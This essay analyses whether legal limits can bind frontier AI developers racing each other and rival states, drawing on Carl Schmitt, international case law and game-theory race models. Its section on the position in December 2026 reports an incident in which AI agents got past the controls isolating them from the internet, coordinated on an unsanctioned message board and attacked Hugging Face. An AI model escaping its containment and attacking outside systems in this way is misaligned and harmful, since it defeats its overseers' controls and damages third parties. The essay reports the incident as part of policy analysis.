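# Whether Law Can Bind AI Developers in a Competitive Race

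## What it means for a law to bind a developer in a race

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In the United States people usually count five: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta; and SpaceX's AI division, which some sources still call xAI. China has its own developers, slightly behind. Legislators, state prosecutors and some of the companies have proposed legal limits on how fast these developers may move and what risks they may take. The standard reply is that a limit gives a rival the lead. The question is whether a law can change what a developer does while a rival is close behind.

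AI developers compete for customers, researchers and investors' money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the largest public offering in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Developers also compete to have the most capable model, and that lead changes hands quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This is one estimate from someone with a stake in the race, but it gives a scale for judging whether a delay is long or short.

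The monthly contest also has a larger prize, recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. No developer has reached that point, but one that did might gain a permanent lead, so a delay of a few weeks can seem serious to people who would dismiss it in another industry. Race pressure is the incentive to move faster, or take more risk, because a rival may otherwise get ahead.

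### The position in December 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal tests of its models' hacking ability when its agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) got around the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. An outside inquiry, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had traded messages on an unsanctioned board and some 700 had joined the attack, according to the summary in Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". Since then, the heads of the largest developers have endorsed a slower pace, all within nine hours on one Saturday, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most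 powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Nonprofits, Florida and a group of eight other states have also asked courts to restrict development. Legislation has moved more slowly. A California disclosure law is in force, and Tam's *United States* lists a New York act that starts in January 2027 and Illinois audits that start in 2028. Congress has three serious bills before it but has passed none, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), which also reports that the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors and that Democrats take control of Congress in January.

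### Two competitions at once

The stakes of competition between companies are commercial. A developer that falls behind loses customers and staff, and in the worst case a competitor buys what is left of it and its engineers find other jobs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of a race to the bottom spurred on by commercial incentives, but he also thinks rivalry can spread responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is a chief executive describing his own strategy, so his account deserves some skepticism, but the mechanism is plausible.

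In the competition between the United States and China, some analysts believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, could dominate the rest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which opposes racing, describes how this belief affects two armed powers. Each speeds up because it fears that the other will overtake it, and either might strike before that happens. An existential rival is a competitor whose victory an actor regards as a threat to its own survival or way of life. One government can easily see another this way. It would be strange for Anthropic to see Google this way, although company leaders do cite governments' fears in their own arguments, as Amodei does when he rejects a pause partly because "we must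 not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, some of the pressure comes from the belief in a race, and acting on that belief could cause one.

Surveys of risk tend to group competition between developers with competition between states. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. Its category of "competitive dynamics" covers both developers and "state-like actors" that rush out unsafe systems for strategic or economic advantage. Assuming that nobody adds new precautions, the experts gave this risk a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm (something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years. Assuming pragmatic precautions, their estimate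 was no longer above 10%. Both figures are expert opinions about the future, and the lower one also assumes that somebody adopts the precautions, when it is disputed whether anybody would do so in a race.

### Why nobody would obey

The case against legal limits is strongest when it assumes that developers have good intentions. Suppose one company leads another by three months, and a rule would delay whoever obeys it by three months. If only the leader obeys, it loses its lead. Researchers notice, then customers, and the money for the next model goes to the company that ignored the rule. The leader's sacrifice has not made anyone safer either, because the dangerous model exists anyway and belongs to the less careful company. So even a developer that cared only about safety would have a reason to disobey. Every developer can work this out, and can work out that the others have too, and a single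 defector is enough to undermine the rule for the rest. Punishment also deters less when a developer sees a rival as an existential threat, since no fine compares with what it expects to lose by falling behind. The argument concludes that nobody will obey a limit that puts them at a real disadvantage, so a limit that everybody obeys probably isn't holding anyone back.

This is a good argument, but it holds only if three things are true. The delay has to be long compared with the gap between competitors. A temporary lead has to turn into a lasting one, which is uncertain, and Rendall and colleagues note that some writers expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. And at least one serious competitor has to be outside the rule, or able to break it without serious consequences. Legislators have little influence over the length of the gap, but they can do a good deal about who the rule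 covers and the consequences of breaking it.

Companies' conduct in the autumn of 2026 only partly fits the argument. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model (the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities) by at least six weeks, which Amodei called a "very substantial" delay. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, as Freedom Bunker points out. A company driven entirely by race pressure would not have waited. But Anthropic continued smaller research projects, according to UA.News, and Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that the company had released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier the same month. The delay is therefore evidence that a developer will voluntarily give up some of its position, but it doesn't show whether law can bind one, because no law required the delay and Anthropic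 could have ended it at any time.

### When a rule binds

A binding constraint is a rule that makes an actor do something it would not otherwise have done, at a time when obeying weakens its competitive position.

Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic now keeps any newly trained model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, with an exemption for safety work, and that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A statute that required only the 14 days would change nothing at Anthropic on the day it passed, and one could fairly say that it did not bind the company. With the same wording, it would begin to bind once a competitor overtook Anthropic and the people in charge wanted to drop the waiting period but could not.

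A high rate of compliance is therefore weak evidence that a law binds developers. They may comply because the rule requires what they do anyway, or because complying has not yet set them back in the race. Voluntary arrangements are never tested this way, because developers can opt out. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models before release when developers choose to submit them. In September 2026 Mondaq reported that Anthropic had decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1, a first for a major model.

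### Four ways to fail

Suppose a fictional country passes a Waiting Act, which requires developers to wait 60 days after they finish training a frontier model before using it to help build the next one. The country's leading developer is a company named Halyard.

The act may not cover what Halyard does. If it applies only to models "released to the public", Halyard can legally keep its best model internal and use it to build a successor. Real law had a similar gap in July 2026. By OpenAI's account, the model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that the company never meant to release. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, on the rules that applied to it: "no oversight, no requirements, no licensing". That slightly overstates the gap, since California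 had a statute, but federal law required no licence, and OpenAI set the terms on which outsiders could investigate. Gaps also open when technology changes faster than political institutions, which Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares to Tolkien's slow-moving Treebeard.

In another case, the act does cover internal use, but Halyard breaks it. On the tenth day, the company puts the model to work anyway and records the hours under another project. Inspectors discover this in the spring, a court imposes a fine of $40 million, and Halyard pays. By then the successor is on sale and has earned many times the amount of the fine. Everyone responsible for applying the law did so, but the penalty was too small and came too late.

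The act may also go unenforced. Suppose that this time the regulator has the logs by the twelfth day and has the power to shut down Halyard's computers. She doesn't use it, because Halyard's model runs part of the country's air defence, a minister has telephoned, and her office has only nine lawyers. The penalty in the act is ruinous, but Halyard's managers know about the minister's call and treat the penalty as zero.

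Last, the legislature may repeal or waive the act when it becomes burdensome. Halyard complies fully for forty days. On the forty-first, a foreign competitor announces a stronger model, and within a week parliament suspends the waiting period, citing a national emergency. Halyard's record would show perfect compliance, but the act still failed because parliament suspended it the only time that obeying it would have put Halyard at a disadvantage.

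The stories differ in whether the drafters, the company, the regulator or the legislature gives way. Heavier fines would have helped only where Halyard broke the act. They do not fix a gap in the wording, and they may do harm when the regulator is reluctant or parliament is frightened, because the more a penalty would hurt the national champion, the stronger the case for not imposing it.

### Who stands above the competitors

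Whether law can work in an AI race depends almost entirely on whether the competitors are companies or states. Companies are subject to a state whose courts can give them orders and whose police can enforce those orders, but states have no higher authority over them. People arguing about the race often switch between the two cases without saying so.

Among companies in one country, the claim that a developer who obeys the law will lose the race assumes that some competitor is not bound by the same law. A common rule removes that problem because it applies to every competitor at once. If all five American developers must wait 60 days, none of them falls behind the others by waiting. Some may still be tempted to cheat, but courts deal with cheating in many trades where it is profitable. Developers seem to understand the advantage of a common rule. When Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from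 developing new models without outside oversight, a company spokesperson answered that OpenAI wanted policies "that apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company", according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. That answer may be an excuse, but a sincere company worried about falling behind would say the same thing.

An American common rule does not bind Chinese developers, though, so the argument about racing applies again between the two countries. If the lead over China is six to twelve months, a single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of it, on the pessimistic assumption that the waiting companies got nothing else done and the Chinese ones did not slow down. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, summarizes Amodei's answer, which is that the United States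 has other means of holding China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The blogger agrees, despite attacking much else in Amodei's essay. Both may be right about one waiting period, but more of the lead would be lost if every new model required another.

A further difficulty is that the state governing the companies is itself a competitor. Hindustan Times notes that the Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale for fear of losing ground to China. A government with that fear can choose not to write a common rule, or write one and then behave like Halyard's regulator or parliament.

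No common rule can bind the two governments in the same sense. Scholars of international relations call this anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority over states rather than disorder. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace anarchy with a hierarchy that it leads, and each side would fear the other doing so. Until that happens, no court can enforce an order for Washington or Beijing to stop a training run. Any agreement between them would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off. If each government believes it would not survive the other's victory, it is not obvious what could make breaking the agreement the worse choice.

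## Whether law can hold between enemies who fear for their survival

The German jurist Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) thought that when two groups each see the other as a threat to their existence, no general rule or court can settle the conflict between them. Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933, defended Hitler's killing of political opponents and helped to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he never repented. Scheuerman (2020), in *The End of Law*, ties these choices closely to Schmitt's legal theory. He thinks Schmitt consistently gave the worst possible answers but sometimes asked good questions, and that anyone who wants to defend the rule of law has to answer him.

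### Who counts as an enemy

Schmitt's essay *The Concept of the Political* (2007), first published in 1927, starts from the idea that each field of human activity has its own basic distinction. Morality distinguishes good from evil, economics distinguishes the profitable from the unprofitable, and politics distinguishes friends from enemies. An enemy in this sense is someone alien enough that, in the extreme case, the two sides could fight. He need not be wicked, and doing business with him may even be profitable.

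Schmitt uses "fighting" to mean killing. An enemy exists only where one group able to fight confronts another, so private hatred doesn't make someone an enemy. A quarrel over almost any subject, including religion, class or trade, can become political once it divides people into groups willing to fight.

Schmitt claims that only the participants can judge whether an adversary means to destroy their way of life. Neither a rule laid down in advance, such as a treaty, nor a neutral third party, such as an international court, can settle this for them. If Schmitt is right, a treaty limiting AI training would hold between the United States and China only until one of them concluded that complying endangered its existence.

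He limits the claim to the extreme case. He denies that nations are always on the verge of war and accepts that avoiding war may be the sensible policy. Two governments could be enemies in his sense and still keep hundreds of agreements about air traffic and patents.

The idea that only the participants can judge comes from an analogy with self-defence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone facing an attacker can't delegate the decision to hit back, and Schmitt treats a threatened nation the same way. But a nation can disappear as a political community while all its members survive, and it partly chooses the identity it defends, so its "survival" can mean very different things. A government that says it would not survive a rival's victory in AI might expect the rival to destroy its cities, dictate its constitution, or merely replace it as the leading power. Losing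 the lead is a real loss, but few people would accept it as a reason to break any law whatever.

The analogy with self-defence also proves less than Schmitt needs. Victims of an attack may use force before anyone else has judged whether it is justified, but they are not the only judges, because a court can decide afterwards whether the danger was real and whether the force was excessive.

### Who decides on the exception

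Schmitt had already made a second argument, about law inside a state, in *Political Theology* (1922). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, the argument begins with the claim that legal rules presuppose normal conditions. A rule about contracts or elections has predictable results only while society works more or less as the drafters expected. Nobody can list future emergencies or the measures each will require. A constitution can at most name the person who will decide whether an emergency exists, and that person may have to set the law aside altogether. Schmitt calls whoever can in fact do this the sovereign. He concludes that every legal order rests on somebody's decision, not on a rule.

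He would not have been surprised that the fictional parliament suspended its Waiting Act when a foreign competitor pulled ahead. On his theory, better drafting could not have prevented this, because a state must be able to suspend its own laws to protect itself, and the people who can suspend them also decide when the state needs protection.

There are good objections to Schmitt's view. Law can name the person who interprets a rule, set conditions for declaring an emergency and limit what the government may do during one. These limits aren't meaningless just because officials may abuse them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in many Western democracies nobody seems able to suspend the whole legal order. It would be odd to conclude that these countries have no law. A ruler who declares an emergency also needs enough people to go along with it, so even Schmitt's sovereign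 has to consider what others regard as normal.

Schmitt's own career is a further reason for caution. Article 48 of the constitution of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the world wars, gave the president emergency powers, and Schmitt read them so broadly that every constitutional right became subject to the president's discretion. He also opposed having a court protect the constitution. Scheuerman reports that Schmitt advised the emergency governments that followed the economic crash of 1929, and that he helped prepare the legal case for those who unconstitutionally removed the government of Prussia in 1932. Scheuerman thinks Schmitt helped destroy the republic, though some of Schmitt's admirers say he tried to save it. Scheuerman also thinks Schmitt's ideas about emergencies are probably his most significant contribution to legal thought.

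### Lawful enemies

In *The Nomos of the Earth* (1950), Schmitt describes a long period in which law did restrain enemies, though his ideas discussed so far seem to leave no room for it. He thinks that between the rise of the modern state and the First World War, European states shared a body of public law that limited war without forbidding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how he thought this worked.

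Each state could decide for itself whether to go to war, and the others treated both sides as lawful belligerents whatever they thought of the cause. Since neither side was treated as a criminal, they could make peace without settling who was to blame. Other states were free to stay neutral, which kept wars small. Each side had reason to observe rules about civilians and their property because it was fighting an equal with the same rights. Schmitt thought that twentieth-century efforts to outlaw aggressive war ruined this arrangement, because once one side is treated as a criminal, it is hard to justify giving it equal rights or staying neutral.

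On this account, restraint in war depends on how each side regards the other, not on a court or an army above them both. Two states would observe limits while each saw the other as a lawful equal, and would drop them once either saw the other as an outlaw or a monster, even if their weapons stayed the same. Schmitt later divided enemies along these lines into "real" enemies, with whom one can eventually settle by dividing territory, and "absolute" enemies, with whom no such settlement is possible.

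This theory is more hopeful than the one in Schmitt's earlier work, since it allows law to hold between people who might kill each other. It also makes the law fragile, because the law depends on a state of mind that nobody can enforce. The theory fits AI badly, because two states can draw a border and each stay behind it, but there is no obvious equivalent of a border for a lead in AI. A government that believes the winner will control everyone else cannot offer its rival half of the victory. Officials who describe the other country as bent on ruling the world are describing an absolute enemy, in Schmitt's terms.

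His history is open to doubt. The restraint he admired applied among Europeans but not to their conquests overseas. He also put the theory to political use during the war, presenting Nazi Germany as a regional power that wanted other states to keep out of its sphere, and its wars as the birth of a new world order. The Cold War is also hard to explain with his theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither superpower would give up its universal ideology, which should have made them absolute enemies, yet they were quite successful in keeping their conflict from becoming open war. They even signed arms treaties. Something other than mutual respect must have restrained them, probably fear of retaliation.

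### Disputes too political for a court

Lawyers between the wars argued over a narrower version of Schmitt's claim. Governments signing arbitration treaties often exempted disputes that touched their "vital interests" or honour. Some jurists defended these exemptions, saying that such disputes were political by nature and that no judge could resolve them.

Hans Morgenthau, later the best-known realist in the study of international relations, wrote his 1929 doctoral thesis on the limits of international adjudication. He distinguished disputes, which the parties can state as claims of legal right, from tensions, which are struggles over how much power each will have. If two states disagree about a fishing boundary because they care about the fish, a court can settle the matter. But if the boundary has come to represent which of them dominates the region, a ruling will not end the quarrel, and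 the state that expects to gain power over time will not let judges preserve the status quo. Morgenthau agreed with Schmitt that any subject can become political in this way, although he published a critique of the friend–enemy distinction in 1933.

Hersch Lauterpacht's *The Function of Law in the International Community* appeared the same year and attacked the idea that some disputes are political by nature. He argued that national judges decide cases of enormous political importance, and that when no statute covers the point, they reason from principles and precedents to reach an answer. International judges, in his view, can do the same. Lauterpacht applied this even to self-defence, where a state must decide for itself whether to act but a tribunal can later review the decision. He thought disputes stay out of court because governments are unwilling to submit to one.

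Nicaragua's case against the United States in the 1980s gave each of them some support. Nicaragua complained to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, about American backing for rebels and the mining of its harbours. The United States argued, among other things, that a continuing armed conflict was unsuitable for judges to decide. The court disagreed and ruled against it on most points in 1986. By then the American government had withdrawn from the proceedings, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. The court was able to decide the case, as Lauterpacht would have expected, but had great difficulty getting its ruling obeyed.

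Whether a country had trained a model above an agreed limit is a factual question that a court could answer if it had the records. An AI treaty would run into trouble well before that, in getting countries to hand the records over, and Morgenthau would ask why a country that expected to win the race would do so.

### Necessity as a defence

Before the First World War, some German jurists developed a doctrine called *Kriegsraison*, which held that a commander could break the rules of war if necessity required it, meaning that there was no other way to escape extreme danger or achieve the purpose of the war. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, used similar reasoning on 4 August 1914, when he told parliament that troops had entered neutral Belgium. He admitted that this violated international law but said that "necessity knows no law", because France stood ready to invade and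 could wait, while Germany could not.

The trials after 1945 rejected the doctrine. When defendants at Nuremberg argued that Germany had invaded Norway to forestall a British landing, the International Military Tribunal answered that a claim of self-defence must ultimately be open to investigation and judgment if anyone is to enforce international law. In a later trial of German generals, the *Hostages* case of 1948, American judges held that military necessity excuses breaking a definite rule only if the rule itself makes an exception for it. The judges who tried managers of the Krupp steel and arms company gave the best reason, which was that states wrote the laws of war for emergencies, so letting a belligerent ignore them whenever he thinks his situation critical would abolish them.

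The same reasoning would apply to a law about AI races. If legislators require a waiting period because competition makes developers careless, a close competitor cannot be a good reason to waive it, because they wrote the law for that situation.

But the trials took place because Germany had lost. Schmitt, who wrote a brief for the defence of the industrialist Friedrich Flick, disputed their legitimacy, and even those who reject his view can see that nobody tried the victors. The prospect of a later trial deters only those who might have to face one. A government that expected AI to give it a permanent advantage would have little reason to fear a trial.

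The International Court of Justice came closest to addressing the plea of survival directly in 1996. The UN General Assembly had asked it in December 1994 whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges answered that it would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that they could not conclude definitively whether it would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when "the very survival of a State would be at stake". They split seven to seven on this part of the answer, and the president's casting vote carried it. Three of the seven dissenters thought that use would be unlawful even then. Another, Rosalyn Higgins, objected that the Court should not have declined to answer. Lauterpacht had said that judges must not leave this kind of gap in the law.

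The judges conceded fairly little to Schmitt in the opinion. They held unanimously that any use of nuclear weapons would have to comply with the humanitarian rules of war, and they did not say that a state in danger may do as it likes. They were also discussing self-defence, which the UN Charter allows in response to an armed attack, and a foreign company's training run is not one, however worrying it may be. Still, half of the judges on the world's highest court would not say that law applies in full when a state's existence is at stake.

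### Whether politics limits a government more than law

Two American law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, brought a version of Schmitt's argument into the study of the modern presidency. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that legislatures and courts can do little to control an executive in an emergency. Congress reacts slowly and knows less than the president. Judges rule later still and hesitate to overrule officials who may be preventing a disaster. After the attacks of September 2001 and during the financial crisis of 2008, Congress gave the executive sweeping powers within weeks.

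Posner and Vermeule argue that politics limits presidents far more than statutes do. A president needs public support and wants people to believe him, so he may accept limits voluntarily, for example by appointing members of the other party or letting independent investigators examine his conduct. If they are right, an AI law would restrain a frightened government only to the extent that voters wanted it restrained.

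In 2003 and 2004, Jack Goldsmith ran the Justice Department office that advises the president on the law. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), he argues that the presidency after 2001 faced an unusually dense set of checks, including judges, government lawyers, inspectors general, journalists and human rights groups. When the Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the military commissions at Guantánamo were unlawful, the administration went to Congress for a new statute rather than ignore the ruling.

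How much the ruling changed is debatable, because Congress gave the administration much of what it wanted. But a president who thought statutes didn't matter would not have asked. Goldsmith's evidence comes from a country that was frightened but not close to destruction, so it is less useful for predicting how a government would act if it thought it had three months to save itself.

Daryl Levinson asked in *Parchment and Politics* (2011) why powerful people keep inconvenient constitutional rules when no police force exists to enforce them. His answer is that people build plans and institutions around a rule and come to expect that others will follow it, so reopening the rule puts all of that at risk. A party that loses in court this year may want the same court to restrain its opponents after the next election. On this view, Posner and Vermeule draw too sharp a contrast between law and politics,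 because politics can be the reason people obey the law.

*Law for States* (2009), an earlier article that the two critics, Goldsmith and Levinson, wrote together, argues that constitutional law shares the weakness that often leads people to say international law isn't really law. Nobody stands above a government to enforce its constitution, just as nobody stands above states to enforce treaties. People who dismiss treaties for this reason should have the same doubts about constitutional law, and if they trust constitutions anyway, they have less reason to dismiss treaties.

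Under Levinson's mechanism, a government keeps an inconvenient rule because it expects to need the rule later. It has less reason to do so if it expects to perish soon, or to win so completely that it will never need anyone's cooperation again. Some people expect advanced AI to produce one of those two outcomes, which is why the race is a harder case than most emergencies.

### Companies are not enemies

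Schmitt's argument gives companies almost no support. He writes that "in the domain of economics there are no enemies, only competitors." OpenAI and Google can ruin each other commercially, but neither has a population to defend or soldiers to send. Courts can judge between them as a neutral third party, as they do for other companies every day. The law also doesn't treat a company's survival as sacred, and bankruptcy law provides an orderly way to wind companies up.

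Krupp's managers said at their trial that the regime had left them no choice about using forced labour. The judges found that they had used it willingly, and added that even losing the plant and their jobs would hardly have justified sacrificing the workers. The managers' crimes were far graver than anything in the AI industry, but if losing the firm was no excuse for them, it is hard to see why falling behind a competitor should excuse breaking a safety law.

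A developer can appeal to a government's fear and say that China will win if the developer has to stop. That may be a good argument for changing a law, but it does not entitle the company to ignore one. Even for Schmitt, the state decides who the enemy is, and a company that decided for itself would be claiming the power he wanted to keep from private groups.

Some people at a developer might sincerely believe that a careless rival's model would kill everyone, and a fine would do little to deter them. A court could still order the company to stop. If the company refused, police could enter its buildings and officials could cut the power to its data centres, and its beliefs would make little difference to their ability to do so.

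More of Schmitt's argument holds for states, which have no police or compulsory court above them. But he assumes that a political community has an unlimited right to preserve itself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he never shows why its existence should have supreme value. His claim about who may judge is also weak, because at most it supports a prediction about behaviour. It is quite plausible that a government which believes itself in mortal danger will probably not defer to a court.

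### When the fear is mistaken

The prediction depends on what the government believes, which can be false. Bethmann Hollweg told parliament that France was ready to invade Belgium, but French leaders had refused to let their generals enter first. Germany broke a treaty to preempt such an invasion, and the breach helped bring Britain into the war.

Courts have sometimes been lenient about such mistakes. One defendant in the *Hostages* case, General Lothar Rendulic, had ordered his troops to devastate northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. They never came in the strength he feared. The judges thought the destruction unnecessary in hindsight, but acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have believed it necessary at the time. The rule allowed destruction when war made it imperative. That may be fair to a general with poor information, but it did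 not help the people who lost their homes. An AI law with an exception for national survival would have the same weakness if a government's honest belief were enough to invoke the exception.

Fear defeats a law just as thoroughly when the fear is mistaken. If American officials wrongly believe that China is about to build a decisive AI system, they will waive a waiting period as quickly as if they were right. This is why Rendall and colleagues' doubts about whether China is racing at all matter.

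Outsiders can still help when a government's fear rests on a mistake. A government that would never let a court decide whether its existence was in danger might still want to know how many advanced chips its rival has, or whether a large training run has begun. An inspector could answer those questions without judging anyone's way of life. If the government believed the inspector, the answers could remove a false fear before anyone acted on it. They would help less with fears about what the rival might do in five years, because no inspection can show what a future government will want.

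## How a race changes the payoff of obeying a rule

Whether a developer obeys a limit depends partly on what it expects to lose by obeying. Game theorists have studied this with simple mathematical models of races, looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. If obeying a rule is an equilibrium, self-interested companies can keep to it. If it isn't, someone has to penalize violations or make them impossible. The models are useful mainly for finding which assumptions make obedience irrational. Their results aren't forecasts, because the modellers chose most of the numbers for illustration.

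### Trading safety for speed

In the best-known model, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is how fast it would work without precautions. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions take time, so each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins.

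A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team's payoff when a rival wins safely depends on its "enmity", e. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, which is roughly how a government sees an existential rival. If the winner's safety level is s, the winner therefore expects a payoff of s, and a loser expects (1 − e)s.

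Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D, so overtaking is worth at most about s − D to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The follower stays behind as long as

s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1. Bova, Müller and Harack give the same formula when they restate the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021).

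With a lead of 0.2 and e, which measures how much the teams mind losing to each other, at 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.4, with the same technology and lead, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance falls to 50%. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

The risk of disaster rises with the number of competitors. Bova and colleagues also give a formula for the average risk when each team's capability is random. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and e = 1, the average chance of disaster is about 83% with two teams and 92% with five. The danger also rises when teams know more about each other, a less expected result from *Racing to the precipice*. The formula suggests this is because a leader who learns that its lead is tiny has to give up nearly all its precautions to keep it.

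### A safety floor on both teams or on one

Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include a law, but adding one is easy. The arithmetic below is not from their paper. Suppose a law requires a safety level of at least 0.9, and every team it covers obeys. The leader is again ahead by 0.2.

If the law covers both teams, the leader can take every precaution and still win, because the follower could overtake it only with a safety level below 0.8, which the law forbids. The chance of disaster is then zero whether e is 1 or 0.4.

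If the law covers only the leader, the leader adopts the legal minimum safety level of 0.9. The follower can then win with a safety level just under 0.7. Winning this way is worth almost 0.7 to the follower, while staying behind is worth 0 if e = 1 and 0.54 if e = 0.4. The follower therefore overtakes in both cases, and the leader loses the race even though it obeyed the law.

| Safety floor of 0.9 | Who wins | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.4 |
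|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 80% | 50% |
| On both teams | Leader | 0% | 0% |
| On the leader only | Follower | 30% | 30% |
| On the leader only, with a third team 0.05 behind the follower | Follower | 95% | 87.5% |

In this model, when there are two teams, a safety floor that binds only the leader makes the race safer, although opponents of one-sided limits usually argue that the leader's sacrifice makes nobody safer. The floor slows the leader so much that the follower can win while taking more precautions than the leader took before. But the leader is worse off, and it would fight the law or move elsewhere.

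The argument holds again when a third team is close behind the second. The floor takes the only team with a comfortable lead out of contention, and the two remaining teams are so close that each has to cut precautions to stay ahead of the other. A one-sided rule is therefore most dangerous when the teams it doesn't bind are close competitors.

Another problem with a one-sided floor in this model is that, whatever the numbers, it constrains the leader only when obeying it means losing the race. The leader would already choose D/e, the most safety it can provide without losing. A floor below D/e therefore requires nothing the leader wouldn't do anyway, and a leader that obeys a floor above D/e loses.

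### Why a worse disaster may not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which companies would not slow down by themselves, however bad the possible disaster. When a catastrophe hurts every player equally, the harm reduces the payoffs from going first and going second by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which is larger.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) restates the formulas, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose launching an AI costs a firm 1 and goes safely half the time. If it goes badly, each of two firms loses 10. If it goes safely, the firm that launched first gets 90% of a prize V and the other gets 10%. Going first then has an expected payoff of 0.45V − 6, and following has one of 0.05V − 5. Going first is better than following once V passes 2.5, but it doesn't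 break even until V reaches about 13.3. Between those values, a range the paper calls the Suicide Region, each firm would rather launch than let the other do it, even though both expect to lose.

If each firm instead loses 20 in the disaster, the firms still start racing at 2.5, but the break-even point rises to about 24.4. A worse disaster therefore widens the region between these two points without making the firms more careful.

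Kapelko lists three remedies from the earlier work: making the firm that causes the harm pay for it, sharing the winnings, and verification during the final sprint. All three require someone with the power to compel the firms. Kapelko's own proposal is a voluntary broker that would arrange joint projects between labs and spend its fees on safety research. The proposal works only if that research doesn't also make AI more capable, which is hard to guarantee.

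The pessimistic result depends on the assumption that one firm's restraint does not lower the total risk. The firm that holds back suffers the catastrophe anyway, because its rival launches. If restraint did lower the risk, the size of the disaster would matter again.

### When firms would slow down by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, make that assumption and ask when two profit-seeking firms would pace themselves without a government. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g, slower than a racing firm. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Even during a pause, models above the threshold remain dangerous until safety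 catches up.

A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate, β. The firm discounts future profits at rate r. In the simplest case, the disaster has a constant hazard, λ (the rate at which it arrives if it hasn't happened yet), whenever the leading firm is above the threshold.

Suppose the two firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed g with no risk, and each firm's profits grow at g(α − β). If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard works like additional discounting. The value of each course, per unit of current profit, is

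pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow down.

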